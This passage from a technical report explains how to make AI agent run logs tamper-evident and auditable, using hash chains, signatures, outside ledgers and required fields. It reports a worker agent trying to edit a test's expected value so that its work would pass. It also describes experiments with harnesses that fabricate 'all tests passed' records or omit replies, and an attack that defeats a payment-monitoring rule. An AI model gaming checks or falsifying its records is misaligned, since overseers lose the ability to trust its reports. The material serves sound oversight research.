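People use "replay" for three operations that provide different evidence:

| Operation | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| rebuild the state from recorded outputs | what the harness should have known and decided | depends on complete and accurate records |
| call the model again | how the model responds to the same input now | the answer may differ from the original |
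| repeat outside actions | how the service responds now | may change the world a second time |

Rebuilding the state requires no model calls. An auditor can use the rebuilt state to check whether the example's harness was right to start attempt 3 with $1.10 left. Rebuilding gives the same result each time if the code is the same and the log contains everything that influenced a decision. L3M, for example, lets agents write small programs that decide how to handle incoming events. It saves each decision, and a replay reads the saved decision instead of running the program again.

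The rebuilt state may still omit part of what the model received. L3M adds short, model-dependent notes to each request and does not store them in the log. Eisenach and colleagues point out that reproducing a request exactly also requires the original notes and the version of the code that formatted the request.

Calling the model again produces a new response rather than recovering the original one. If the trace shows the worker trying to edit the test on attempt 2, but the worker doesn't try when called again, the trace could still be accurate. Ten more calls that all include the edit would suggest that the input tends to cause it, but wouldn't prove that it happened in the original run. If the provider has since changed the model, the new responses are even weaker evidence about that run.

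Repeating outside actions is the riskiest of the three, and it usually reveals little about what happened before. Successfully sending an email again shows only that the mail service works now. Idempotency keys are a partial exception, because a service that returns the stored result of the first request confirms that it received that request. But if the service has no record of the key, it may perform the action for the first time. An auditor who only wants to know what happened should use a read-only query or a test copy of the service.

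*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains why recovery software has to keep these operations apart. The usual remedy for a failed task is to run it again, which relies on the task giving the same output and doing no harm when repeated. Agents meet neither condition. The paper proposes logging every model output and tool response and attaching keys to tool calls, so that a replay can use the recorded outputs without repeating the calls' effects.

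### Durable execution

Commercial systems such as Temporal and Restate already recover long-running programs in this way. According to *LogAct* (2026), these systems record every operation whose result could vary and use the records during recovery. An agent loop could run on such a system as ordinary code, with each worker turn and each check as a recorded operation.

After the crash following attempt 2, the system would run the loop's code again from the first line, where the attempt count is zero. When the code called the worker for attempt 1, the system would return the saved result without starting the worker. It would do the same for the check and for attempt 2. The code would reach the point of the crash with two attempts counted and $0.90 spent, without paying for any work twice. Attempt 3 has no saved result, so the system would start the worker to run it.

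Recovering a run from its log works only if the code takes the same path each time. A loop that reads the clock or chooses a random number outside a recorded operation might branch differently on the second run, and so might one that a developer has edited since the crash. *Agent libOS* mentions a formal proof for a similar system, Durable Functions, and the proof's result about replay also covers only deterministic code.

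Durable execution also cannot remove the gap between an action and its record. If a worker posts a comment and the system crashes before saving the result, a retry will post the comment again unless the service recognises the request's idempotency key.

*LogAct* argues that agents fit these systems poorly, because the model chooses each step as it goes and there is no predefined way to undo its actions. The first objection seems the weaker of the two for an agent loop, because the loop's control flow is fixed and a recorded reply leads to the same next step on every replay. Eisenach and colleagues describe L3M's log as this pattern, with the model call as the largest recorded operation.

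Bhardwaj and colleagues call Temporal's event history the most complete record of its kind, but note that it documents what the system did, not whether an independent checker accepted the work. A loop that runs on Temporal still needs to save its evaluation records.

### Effects that the harness cannot undo

Restoring the state recorded in a log does not by itself undo the run's effects outside the log. L3M saves a file's contents before a file tool changes it, so it can restore the file when someone rewinds, but only until Git's routine clean-up removes the saved copy. L3M cannot undo a web request or a change it has pushed to another server. It still classes some of these actions as "tame", meaning that they can run without review, because a person has approved the possible destinations in advance. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a tame action is reversible.

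A second action can make up for some outside effects. A refund can offset a payment, and redeploying the old version can replace a faulty one. Database researchers call a series of steps with such compensating actions a saga. Somebody has to define the compensating action for each tool, and some actions have none. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have read the original.

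The log should record a compensation as a new action linked to the original, with its own intention, key and result, because it can fail or run twice like any other action. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes keeping a list of compensations for effects that the system cannot roll back. The original entry also has to stay in the log. In Li's benchmark, a double charge counts as a duplicate even after a refund, since the customer was still charged twice.

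## Protecting the log and checking it against a second record

An auditor who rebuilds a run from its log has to assume that the entries are true and that nobody has changed them. If somebody deletes an entry after the run, the auditor can still rebuild the run but will get the wrong state. A harness can make later changes detectable by linking the entries with digests. To find entries that were false or missing from the start, the auditor needs a second record that the harness did not write.

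### A hash chain over three attempts

In a hash chain, each entry contains the digest of the entry before it. The harness calculates an entry's own digest from that earlier digest and the entry's content:

digest of entry *n* = SHA-256(digest of entry *n* − 1, content of entry *n*)

The chain starts from an agreed value, such as 0000. For the three attempts of the constructed example it could look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

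| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attempt 1: reject, $0.40, trace 93e1 | 0000 | 6b1e |
| 2 | attempt 2: reject, $0.50, trace b7d0 | 6b1e | c904 |
| 3 | attempt 3: pass, $0.45, trace 0fa6 | c904 | 27fa |

Each entry includes the digest of its attempt trace, so the chain also protects the traces, wherever the harness stores them.

On attempt 2, the worker tried to change the price that the test expected, and the harness refused. Suppose somebody wants to hide this and deletes the step from the stored trace. The deletion leaves a mismatch, and each repair moves the mismatch further along:

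| Change | What no longer matches |
|---|---|
| delete the step from the trace | the trace now has the digest 48cc, but entry 2 lists b7d0 |
| write 48cc into entry 2 | entry 2 now has the digest e315, but its label is c904 |
| relabel entry 2 as e315 | entry 3 still gives c904 as the previous digest |
| write e315 into entry 3 | entry 3 now has the digest 5d72, but its label is 27fa |
| relabel entry 3 as 5d72 | nothing inside the log |

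To hide an edit to attempt 2, the editor has to rewrite every entry from there to the end. The rewritten log is consistent, so only someone who kept the original final digest, 27fa, can tell that the log has changed. Programmers call the final digest the head of the chain.

The harness and the auditor must calculate digests from the same bytes. Reordering the fields in a JSON record or adding spaces between them changes its digest but not its data, so a program that only reformats the log would appear to have tampered with it. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of agent actions that avoids this by requiring a standard layout, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme.

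### What a chain alone misses

A chain cannot show that entries are missing from the end of a log. If somebody deletes entry 3, the last one, entries 1 and 2 still match, and the run appears to have stopped after attempt 2. The harness can add a closing entry, such as the budget outcome with its count of three attempts, so an auditor who doesn't find one knows the log is incomplete. But a crash also leaves a log without a closing entry, so the auditor cannot tell whether the run crashed or somebody deleted the end of the log.

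Someone could also delete all the records of a run without breaking a link, because Msebenzi defines chains within a single session. A harness could reduce this risk by copying the head of each run's log into the first entry of the next run.

A chain also does not prevent a full rewrite, because anyone who can write to the log can recalculate every digest. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues supply a verifier for their hash-chained log. Someone who has only the run's folder can use it to confirm that every loop reported as done has a checker's verdict in the log, but they still have to trust that nobody rebuilt the log before handing over the folder.

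A chain also protects entries that were false when written, because the harness calculates the digest from whatever it writes. For example, if the same software had recorded a false checker name, the chain would not have broken.

### Signatures, outside timestamps and hash trees

A digital signature limits who can rewrite the log without detection. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the harness signs the head 27fa, the signature covers all three attempts. An intruder who can write to the log but lacks the private key can rebuild the chain but cannot sign the new head. If the harness signs every entry, the intruder can still remove attempt 3, because entry 2 then becomes the last entry and its signature is genuine.

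A signature does not protect a log against the person who holds the key. In Msebenzi's proposal, an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF and still in progress, the signer is the operator of the software that took the action. A verifier reports each record as VALID, INVALID or UNVERIFIABLE. It must report UNVERIFIABLE if, for example, it cannot obtain the key. Like a checker's "could not judge", this result keeps a check that could not be completed from counting as a pass. VALID means only that the record matches its signature and chain, so the operator could still have signed a false account.

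An outside timestamp makes it harder for the key holder to rewrite the log later. The harness sends the head to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time. The service never sees the log, but its signature proves that a log with this head existed by that time. If the example's harness gets a stamp for 27fa at 10:14:20, nobody can later pass off a rewritten log as the stamped one.

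The log can be changed until the harness obtains the stamp. Attempt 2 ended at 10:09:40, so with a single stamp at the end of the run, someone would have had 4 minutes and 40 seconds to alter its entry. Stamping after each attempt shortens that period. An operator could also obtain stamps for two versions of the log and decide later which to show. To prevent this, the operator has to send each head to someone who would notice two different heads for the same run.

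Hash trees make it cheaper to check a long log. To check an early entry against the head of a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later entry. A hash tree instead combines the digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest, the root, remains. With the three attempts and the budget outcome as its four entries, the example's tree would be:

```
                root
              /      \
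            A          B
          /   \      /   \
        d1     d2  d3     d4
```

An auditor who knows the root can check attempt 2 with only its entry and the digests d1 and B. Hashing the entry gives d2, hashing d1 with d2 gives A, and hashing A with B gives the root. For a log of a million entries, the check takes about 20 digests. The operator could use such a proof to show a customer one attempt without disclosing the others. Short proofs can also show that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. These proofs don't show that the entries are true, because the writer of the log chooses what goes into the tree.

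### Four levels of integrity and an estimate of the cost

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on a scale of four levels:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0: none | anyone with access can change entries without detection |
| 1: append-only | nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no digests bind them |
| 2: hash-chained | changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3: signed | a third party can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system |

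Of the earlier approaches they surveyed, only two offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

Their evidence that protection adds little delay comes from Aegis, a program some of them developed. It intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy and writes level 3 records. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. At the median, Aegis would add about 0.04 seconds to attempt 2 of the example, which made five tool calls and took five and a half minutes.

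The measured time includes extracting the call's content, a round trip over HTTP, classifying the call and evaluating the policy. Signing and chaining are not on this list, although Aegis does both, so the figure is little help in estimating how much time they add.

The scale measures only how well a record resists later changes, so a harness that writes a false entry and signs it immediately would still reach level 3.

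### Valid chains on false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this case by adding a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and modifying aider to write false records during its runs. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never produced, claiming that all the tests had passed. The chain verified on all 28 records. This is predictable from how a hash chain works, but many readers would take "verified" to mean that the record was true.

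Existing frameworks rarely offer even a chain. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and DeepSeek's harness, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind. The other three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and one of them, DeepSeek's harness, also calculated a checksum over its log. The chain in *Bounded Loops*, which was not in the sample, would not have qualified either, because its harness writes both the entries and the digests.

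A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to cite a file and line for each one. A model from another vendor also found no qualifying record and gave the same verdict in fifteen of the sixteen cases. No person checked this part of the audit. Two people rechecked a sample of verdicts on other properties and agreed with the model on 26 of 33, just below the 80% minimum the researchers had set. The audit also excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

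Records can be incomplete even when nobody intends to falsify them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several at once or includes an unsupported argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for another, without saving the reply or the rejection. With GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 run records were missing tool calls. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing: 21 because the model had sent several together, 14 because of a rejected argument, and 2 for unknown reasons. With a DeepSeek model, 12 of 28 records had lost calls in this way.

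Such gaps can mislead someone auditing an agent loop. If the worker had sent its edit to the test alongside another tool call on attempt 2, SWE-agent would have refused both calls without recording them. The record would have looked complete, so the auditor would have had no reason to examine attempt 3 more closely.

Across the main experiments, the researchers found that 33 of the 365 unaltered records were misleading, and 31 of these came from SWE-agent. The total is slightly low because their automatic check missed four of the 19 incomplete SWE-agent records.

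### What a reader can tell from the record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can notice a false record without outside help. They had five harnesses carry out fourteen programming tasks twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the worker's model. They gave the 140 resulting records to three models and asked what the agent had done, what the fault was, and whether anyone had altered the record. Each record came with the output of the failing test before the run and the final change to the code, neither of which the harness had written. Groups of human volunteers answered some of the same questions.

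To study alterations, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, either removing an item, rewriting one or adding something that had not happened. No model examiner saw a copy and its original together.

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged unaltered originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
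| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 | 37% | 10% |

All three models were good at naming the fault, but with only the final code, none named it in more than 17% of runs. Much of the useful material came from outside the harness. Sonnet named the fault in 64% of runs from the test output and the code change alone, with no record of the run. The percentages also depend on which model grades the answers. An answer counted as correct if two of three grading models accepted it, and for Sonnet the individual graders' figures ranged from 72% to 97%.

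A model could answer correctly about the fault without knowing how well the record supported its answer. The models had to quote the passages they relied on, and a fixed rule traced each passage to its author. The rule counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything except the agent's own words, so a test result returned by a tool counted but the agent's statement "All checks pass" did not. This standard is lenient because the same harness had usually saved both the agent's words and the tool output.

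By this rule, 69% of Sonnet's quotations were corroborated, 41% of Gemini's and 48% of DeepSeek's. The models' own ratings gave 87%, 96% and 94%, which overstated the shares by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Only 16% to 22% of their quotations came from material written outside the harness. Human raters agreed with the rule on 82 of 100 quotations, and most of the disagreements would not have favoured the models.

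The researchers predicted that Sonnet's gap would be at least 10 points when the worker used GPT-5.5, and it was 30. An auditor who uses a model to read records should therefore determine the source of each quotation mechanically rather than ask the model how strong its evidence is.

Detection rates for altered records mean little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose someone has altered 100 of 1,000 records. At the rates in the table, Sonnet would flag about 49 of the altered records and 47 of the 900 unaltered ones, so roughly half of its warnings would be wrong. Gemini would flag 85 altered records and about 375 unaltered ones, so more than four in five of its warnings would be wrong.

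These figures apply to fairly careful edits, and cruder ones would presumably be easier to spot. The researchers revised their editing program five times, until a Sonnet model shown both copies side by side could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. A DeepSeek model still could, choosing correctly in 61% of pairs.

The researchers also asked two of the models outright whether aider's false records were faithful accounts. The table shows how many the models called unfaithful:

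| Record | Sonnet | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| model's reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| false paragraph added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Sonnet caught every false paragraph, perhaps because the paragraph mentioned a test run whose output was not in the record. DeepSeek gave 11 warnings about false paragraphs, but these are uninformative because it warned about honest records just as often. Neither model reliably detected missing replies. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted the false paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

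### A ledger outside the harness

An outside ledger gives the auditor something to compare the record with. Dai and colleagues place it where a harness calls the model and where it acts on files and programs, since a harness must do both to do its job.

- At the model boundary, a proxy between the harness and the model provider logs every request and every reply.
- At the environment boundary, the sandbox logs every process that starts and every file that changes. A later version also logs each process's exit code.

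A process that the harness does not control writes the ledger to an append-only database. This process links the rows in a hash chain and gets a timestamp for the latest row from a public service. Another small process copies the harness's record as it is written, so that any later edit to the file is visible. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for reading each record format.

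The chain in this ledger has a small gap because each row's digest covers its author, position, type and content, but not its time. Changing the time therefore wouldn't break the chain. Only the operator could make that change, since the database refuses changes to existing rows. The researchers note that adding the time to the digest would be a trivial fix.

To compare the record with the ledger, a program splits the record into units, each a piece of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call or the output of a tool. It then searches each account for units missing from the other. A unit found only in the ledger was omitted by the harness, and one found only in the record was fabricated or rewritten.

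Applied to attempt 2 of the constructed example, the comparison would work like this:

| Change to the harness's record | What the ledger contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| remove the refused edit of step 2 | the model's reply requesting that edit | omission |
| change "1 passed, 1 deselected" to "2 passed" in step 5 | the original output, which the harness sent back to the model | rewrite |
| add a tool call that runs both test cases | no such call | fabrication |

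The program needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each record format, and a list of exemptions for text that the harness is allowed to write itself. The exemptions depend on an entry's position and type, not its wording, because a harness could copy any exempt wording into a false entry.

Giving the ledger to a model as extra reading was much less useful. In the runs with Sonnet as the worker, it changed the three examiners' rate of naming the fault by about two points or less. The researchers did not test whether examiners with the ledger would notice more alterations.

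The comparison depends on keeping the two writers separate. In the early runs, both writers used the same database account, and the harness inherited the connection details, so it could have added rows in the outside process's name. None of the five harnesses did. For the runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers gave the writers separate accounts and confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No outside connection that bypassed the proxy succeeded in any of these runs.

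### What the comparison found

The strongest test used 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The researchers fixed the rules and the exemptions before the first run. They then altered copies of 66 records, and the program read each copy on its own, as an auditor would, without the original. It found 64 of the 66 alterations:

| Alteration | Found |
|---|---|
| fabrication | 19 of 19 |
| rewrite | 16 of 17 |
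| omission | 29 of 30 |

The search for fabrications and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, which were the SWE-agent records with missing tool calls. Even if the runs were independent, zero false alarms in 84 records would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

A program that never raises an alarm would also flag no clean records, so the researchers had the program compare 199 clean records, including these 84, with ledgers from different tasks. It flagged all 199.

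An earlier test used 115 altered records from runs with a DeepSeek model, in five record formats. The program found 109 of the alterations: 38 of 43 fabrications, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. The number of false alarms is open to dispute because it depends on which exemptions are applied. The program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals when it used only the exemptions that the researchers had named before reading these records, and 1 when it also used the exemptions they added afterwards.

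Most of the 37 had the same harmless cause. The last tool output of a run often doesn't go back to the model, so it appears in the record but not on the model side of the ledger. The researchers had exempted this case for one record format and later extended the exemption to two others. The change was reasonable, but an auditor who had fixed the rules in advance would have faced 37 false alarms, or about one record in three. The figure of 1 measures how well the rules fit records that helped shape them, so the later GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence for the final rules.

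The researchers then ran the other two harnesses, cline and opencode, with GPT-5.5 under the same rules. The program flagged none of their 56 unaltered records as containing fabrications or rewrites, and the paper reports that it found 52 of 56 alterations. The researchers corrected the scoring after getting the result, because their planned script could not read opencode's exported database properly and had found only 3 of the 8 omissions there. Decoding the export raised this to 8. Under the original script, the total would be 47 of 56.

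Dai and colleagues also tested the comparison against deliberate attempts to evade it, which exposed a weakness that they then repaired.

The overhead was modest. The proxy delayed each model call by a median of about 1.2 milliseconds. The content the ledger must hold was 1.08 times the size of the harnesses' own records. In practice the ledger took up 2.78 times their size, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

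### What the ledger cannot settle

The researchers who built the ledger also tested it, using five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks that lasted at most seven minutes each. Their results do not show how many omissions or false alarms to expect when an agent loop runs for hours, starts sub-agents on other machines or uses services that the sandbox cannot observe.

The ledger also depends on the honesty of its operator, who owns the database and could remove the protection against changes, rewrite the rows and rebuild their chain. Timestamps would expose changes to rows that the service had already stamped, but not rows that were false from the start. The operator cannot alter the model provider's own copy of each call, so an auditor can check the ledger against it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and all of them matched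 the ledger byte for byte. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. If the provider keeps no copy, outsiders have no independent record of the model traffic to check against the ledger.

A harness can also give false results to both the model and the record. The researchers modified a harness to replace a failing test's output with a passing result before it reached either one. The model side of the ledger then contained the false result, because the harness had sent it to the model, but the environment side still had the test process's exit code. The exit code revealed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failing test to disguise, and it raised no alarms in 14 control runs.

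An exit code is much less informative than the full output. This matters most for a run's final tool output, which does not go back to the model. If the harness changes that output in its record, the exit code is the only outside evidence. The one rewrite the program missed in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs was a change to a final tool output.

In an agent loop, the checker's last output has the same problem. When the checker rejects an attempt, the harness sends its reason to the worker through the proxy. After the pass on attempt 3, the loop stops and no model receives the result, so it never passes through the proxy. The outside ledger would record that pytest ran and exited with code 0, but not how many cases it ran. The worker's partial test run on attempt 2 also exited with code 0, so the code alone doesn't show that every case ran. Anyone setting up such a ledger should therefore have the outside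 process run the checker, or at least save the checker's complete output.

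## Deciding what to keep and for how long

An outside ledger can reveal an omission in the harness's records only if it holds the missing item. If neither records who approved an action, an auditor can't find out by comparing them. The people who set up a loop therefore have to choose which fields to record before the first run, and the best starting point is the list of rules that somebody may later want to check.

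### Working back from a rule to its fields

Suppose that a further step merges the constructed loop's repair into the main branch of the repository, and that the team has a rule: no merge without prior approval. To check it, an auditor needs the exact commit that each merge added, the approvals with the commit that each one covered, and the order of events. Now suppose the log has no field for approvals and contains this entry:

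```
10:21:40   merge   pull request 41, commit 8c2e   success
```

A colleague may have approved the commit in a chat at 10:18, or nobody may have looked at it. The entry is the same in either case, and more entries in this format would not show which happened.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. If a field that a rule requires is missing from the records of all the steps that could help decide it, which here are the merges and approvals, the outcome is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". The proof is short because they define a rule as decidable only if the relevant records together contain every required field, and they concede that the result is not deep. It matters in practice because one missing column makes a whole class of rules undecidable for every run the loop has made, and later analysis cannot recover a value that left no trace.

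Which fields an auditor needs depends on the case. If a rule requires each merge to be approved by someone other than the author of the change, the approver's name is normally a required field. But a reliable log entry of "approval: none" proves a violation without it. Having a field in the log is also not enough if the harness doesn't always fill it in. If the approval field is blank for some merges, the auditor can't decide whether those merges followed the rule.

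The approval also has to identify the commit. If it lists only "pull request 41" and the worker adds another commit after the approval, the person approved a different version from the one merged into the main branch.

### Four measures of a log

Nian and colleagues also define measures of how much a log contains. Four of them matter most for an agent loop:

- *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that left at least one field in the log.
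- *Record fidelity* looks only at the covered actions. For each one, it takes the share of the fields needed to reconstruct its effect that the log contains, and then averages these shares.
- *Lifecycle coverage* is the share of phases that the log shows. A phase is an unbroken stretch of one kind of activity, such as a worker turn, a check or a wait for approval.
- *Rule decidability* is the share of the rules that an auditor can decide from the log, one way or the other.

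Attempt 2 of the constructed example had five tool calls. Assume that reconstructing a call requires four fields: time, tool, arguments and result. The first log below lists every call but leaves out the arguments. The second has all four fields for the calls it records but omits the refused edit.

| Log | Calls recorded | Fields per recorded call | Action coverage | Record fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
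| no arguments | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| no refused edit | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

With the first log, an auditor would see that the harness refused an edit because tests are read-only, but not that the edit would have changed the expected price from 18.00 to 20.00. That missing detail explains the attempt, but the log still has a fidelity of 0.75 because the measure gives every field the same weight.

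Lifecycle coverage has a similar weakness. The run had six phases, made up of three worker turns and three checks. A log that omits the second check and a log that omits the second worker turn both score 5/6. Nian and colleagues add a companion measure, the *gap burden*, which totals the length of the missing phases. The gap burden would be three seconds for the check and over five minutes for the worker turn. For an auditor, losing the check is arguably worse despite the shorter gap, because the check contained the verdict.

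The first three measures also need a count of what really happened. That count can come from an outside ledger but not from the log under test, because a log that records four of five calls looks complete to anyone who doesn't know about the fifth. Dai and colleagues found 37 calls missing from SWE-agent's records with GPT-5.5. If every call was relevant, its action coverage was 375/412, or 91%.

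Computing rule decidability takes only the log and a list of rules, but the score depends heavily on the list. An empty list scores 1 by convention, and a team could raise its score by adding rules that are easy to decide. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if each measure reaches a threshold, but they don't say where to set the thresholds. The measures are therefore more useful for comparing two log formats against the same rules than for certifying a single format.

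### What recorded runs contain

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) counted the fields in three published collections of agent runs. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, STAC contains chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one, and R-Judge contains labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour.

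| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit approval | 0 of 6,899 | 6 of 483 | 2 of 571 |
| recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| real timestamps | none | none | none |
| state before and after | none | none | none |

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites this result as evidence that current agent logs lack approvals and timestamps. But the collections are benchmarks built to measure attacks and risky behaviour, so they don't show what companies' production logs contain.

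The researchers then replayed the runs through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against formal rules about time and order. No agent ran during the study. Their five general rules each required prior approval for a type of risky action, such as a deletion, a payment or a message to an outsider. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. Because the data contained no approvals, the rules fired on every risky action, including those the user had asked for. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have flagged the same actions.

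The researchers could not tell from the records alone whether approvals were never given or just not recorded, so they looked at how the runs worked. Every AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which sets the task. Nobody had a chance to approve a proposed action, so a better log format would not have captured any approvals. STAC allows several user messages, and a search of their text found language granting permission in 39 of the 483 chains, but in only 3 of those did it come before the harmful step.

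The control was a set of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything. In 52.5% of these runs, the user gave permission before such a change. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval, so a search of the tool calls would have missed these permissions.

A loop that runs overnight resembles AgentDojo. Adding an approval field to its log achieves little unless the loop also pauses and waits for a person. If people give approval by replying in a chat, the harness has to copy the approval into a separate field, with the commit it covers. Otherwise, an auditor will have to guess from the wording of the chat.

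Kekatos and colleagues also measured the effect of adding a single field. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that flagged every payment fired on 11 of 25 harmless runs. Using the payee's identity to flag only payments to accounts that had not appeared before reduced this to 6, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. Twenty-five runs is a small sample, but in a pooled test of 700 harmless banking runs across many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

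The extra field let an attacker make an unknown payee seem known by planting one line that looked like an account record. This defeated the rule in 94% of the runs it had flagged. The researchers fixed this by trusting a payee only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had issued, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. The trace therefore needs an identifier that ties each result to its request. A test without an attacker would not have shown this need, because the two versions of the rule gave the same results on clean data. An attacker who controls the lookup service could still defeat the revised rule.

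Shah and Kathrotia ran a test in the other direction, removing groups of fields from a rich log. They built a harness layer that records every movement of information, for instance from a web page into the model's context or from the context into long-term memory, and planted faults in 120 runs. With all fields, their program found the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the runs. The share fell when they removed a group:

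| Fields removed | Cause found |
|---|---|
| none | 98.3% |
| before-and-after comparisons of shortened text | 83.3% |
| approvals and links to the server's cached state | 65.0% |
| source and destination of each piece of content | 48.3% |

The drops amount to 18, 40 and 60 runs. The test set had six kinds of planted fault, 20 of each. A simple explanation would be that each group of fields makes one, two or three kinds of fault visible, and that those faults disappear almost entirely without it. That agrees with the missing-field result. It also means that the percentages depend on which faults were planted, and these were faults that the paper's own format was designed to record.

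### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these choices legal duties, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the Act, providers develop a system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name, while deployers use it in their work.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | providers, through the system's design | the system must allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime |
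| 19 | providers | keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | deployers | keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

Six months is a minimum. The period has to suit the system's purpose, and other EU or national law, especially data protection law, may set a different one. The words "under their control" matter for agent loops because if a deployer runs the harness on its own machines, the provider may hold no logs, and the duty to keep them falls on the deployer.

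Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release. It lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must record the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk use, the provider has to work out the fields, and can use the same method of starting from a rule.

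These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists by area, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam grading, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

Many coding loops will fall outside the high-risk class, because the class depends on a system's use rather than its technique. Repairing a test in an ordinary repository isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but the same loop design would be high-risk if it ranked job applicants. The classification is less obvious for a loop that writes code for a high-risk product. The product must log its events, but this doesn't by itself make the loop a high-risk system.

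### Guidance and standards

Outside the high-risk class, teams have guidance rather than obligations. Regulators and standards bodies in several jurisdictions increasingly agree that audit trails should at least be automatic, reveal tampering and contain enough to reconstruct a system's chain of decisions. China's national computer emergency response team, for instance, recommends a complete audit log for open-source agents such as OpenClaw. In the United States, the voluntary risk management framework from the standards institute NIST treats traceability as a core characteristic of trustworthy AI, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

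Despite the shared aim, there is no agreed list of fields yet. ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and circulated a draft in 2025. Msebenzi's format and OpenTelemetry's conventions are also unfinished, so a team that starts a loop today has to write its own list.

### Privacy, secrets and storage

A trace detailed enough for an audit may contain customers' emails, passwords from tool output and confidential source code. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose such material to developers and auditors who do not need it. An intruder who gains access to the log gets all of it at once. EU data protection law also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to delete it when the purpose ends. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between protecting this data and keeping detailed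 logs, but leave open which protective techniques keep enough detail for an audit.

A log can hold too much personal data and still lack the one field an auditor needs to settle a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the example of a tool history that shows the agent sent a message but may not show which request authorised the recipient, whether the message included private data or who can retract it. The paper recommends keeping a common record of actions and deriving a limited view of it for each purpose.

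Text records need little storage per run. Shah and Kathrotia's records, which contain identifiers and digests but not full texts, averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand recorded events would need about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte, or over 90 terabytes in six months. The full text of the constructed example (451,000 tokens) would take roughly 1.8 megabytes at four bytes per token, and less if the harness stored repeated instructions only once. Screenshots need much more storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving them for a thousand events takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, and the agent cannot capture an old screen again after the page has changed.

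### What each kind of protection leaves to check

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that trace systems support redaction, retention limits or summaries in place of full content. Each protects the data but somewhat weakens the audit. To compare them, suppose the worker reads a customer's order to reproduce a fault, and the order includes an email address. The team's rule is that the worker never sends a customer's address to an outside service.

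| Technique | What an auditor can still check | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| redaction before saving | that the worker read an order and then called an outside service | whether the call contained the address |
| digest only | whether a text that somebody supplies is the one the worker sent | the content, if nobody kept the text |
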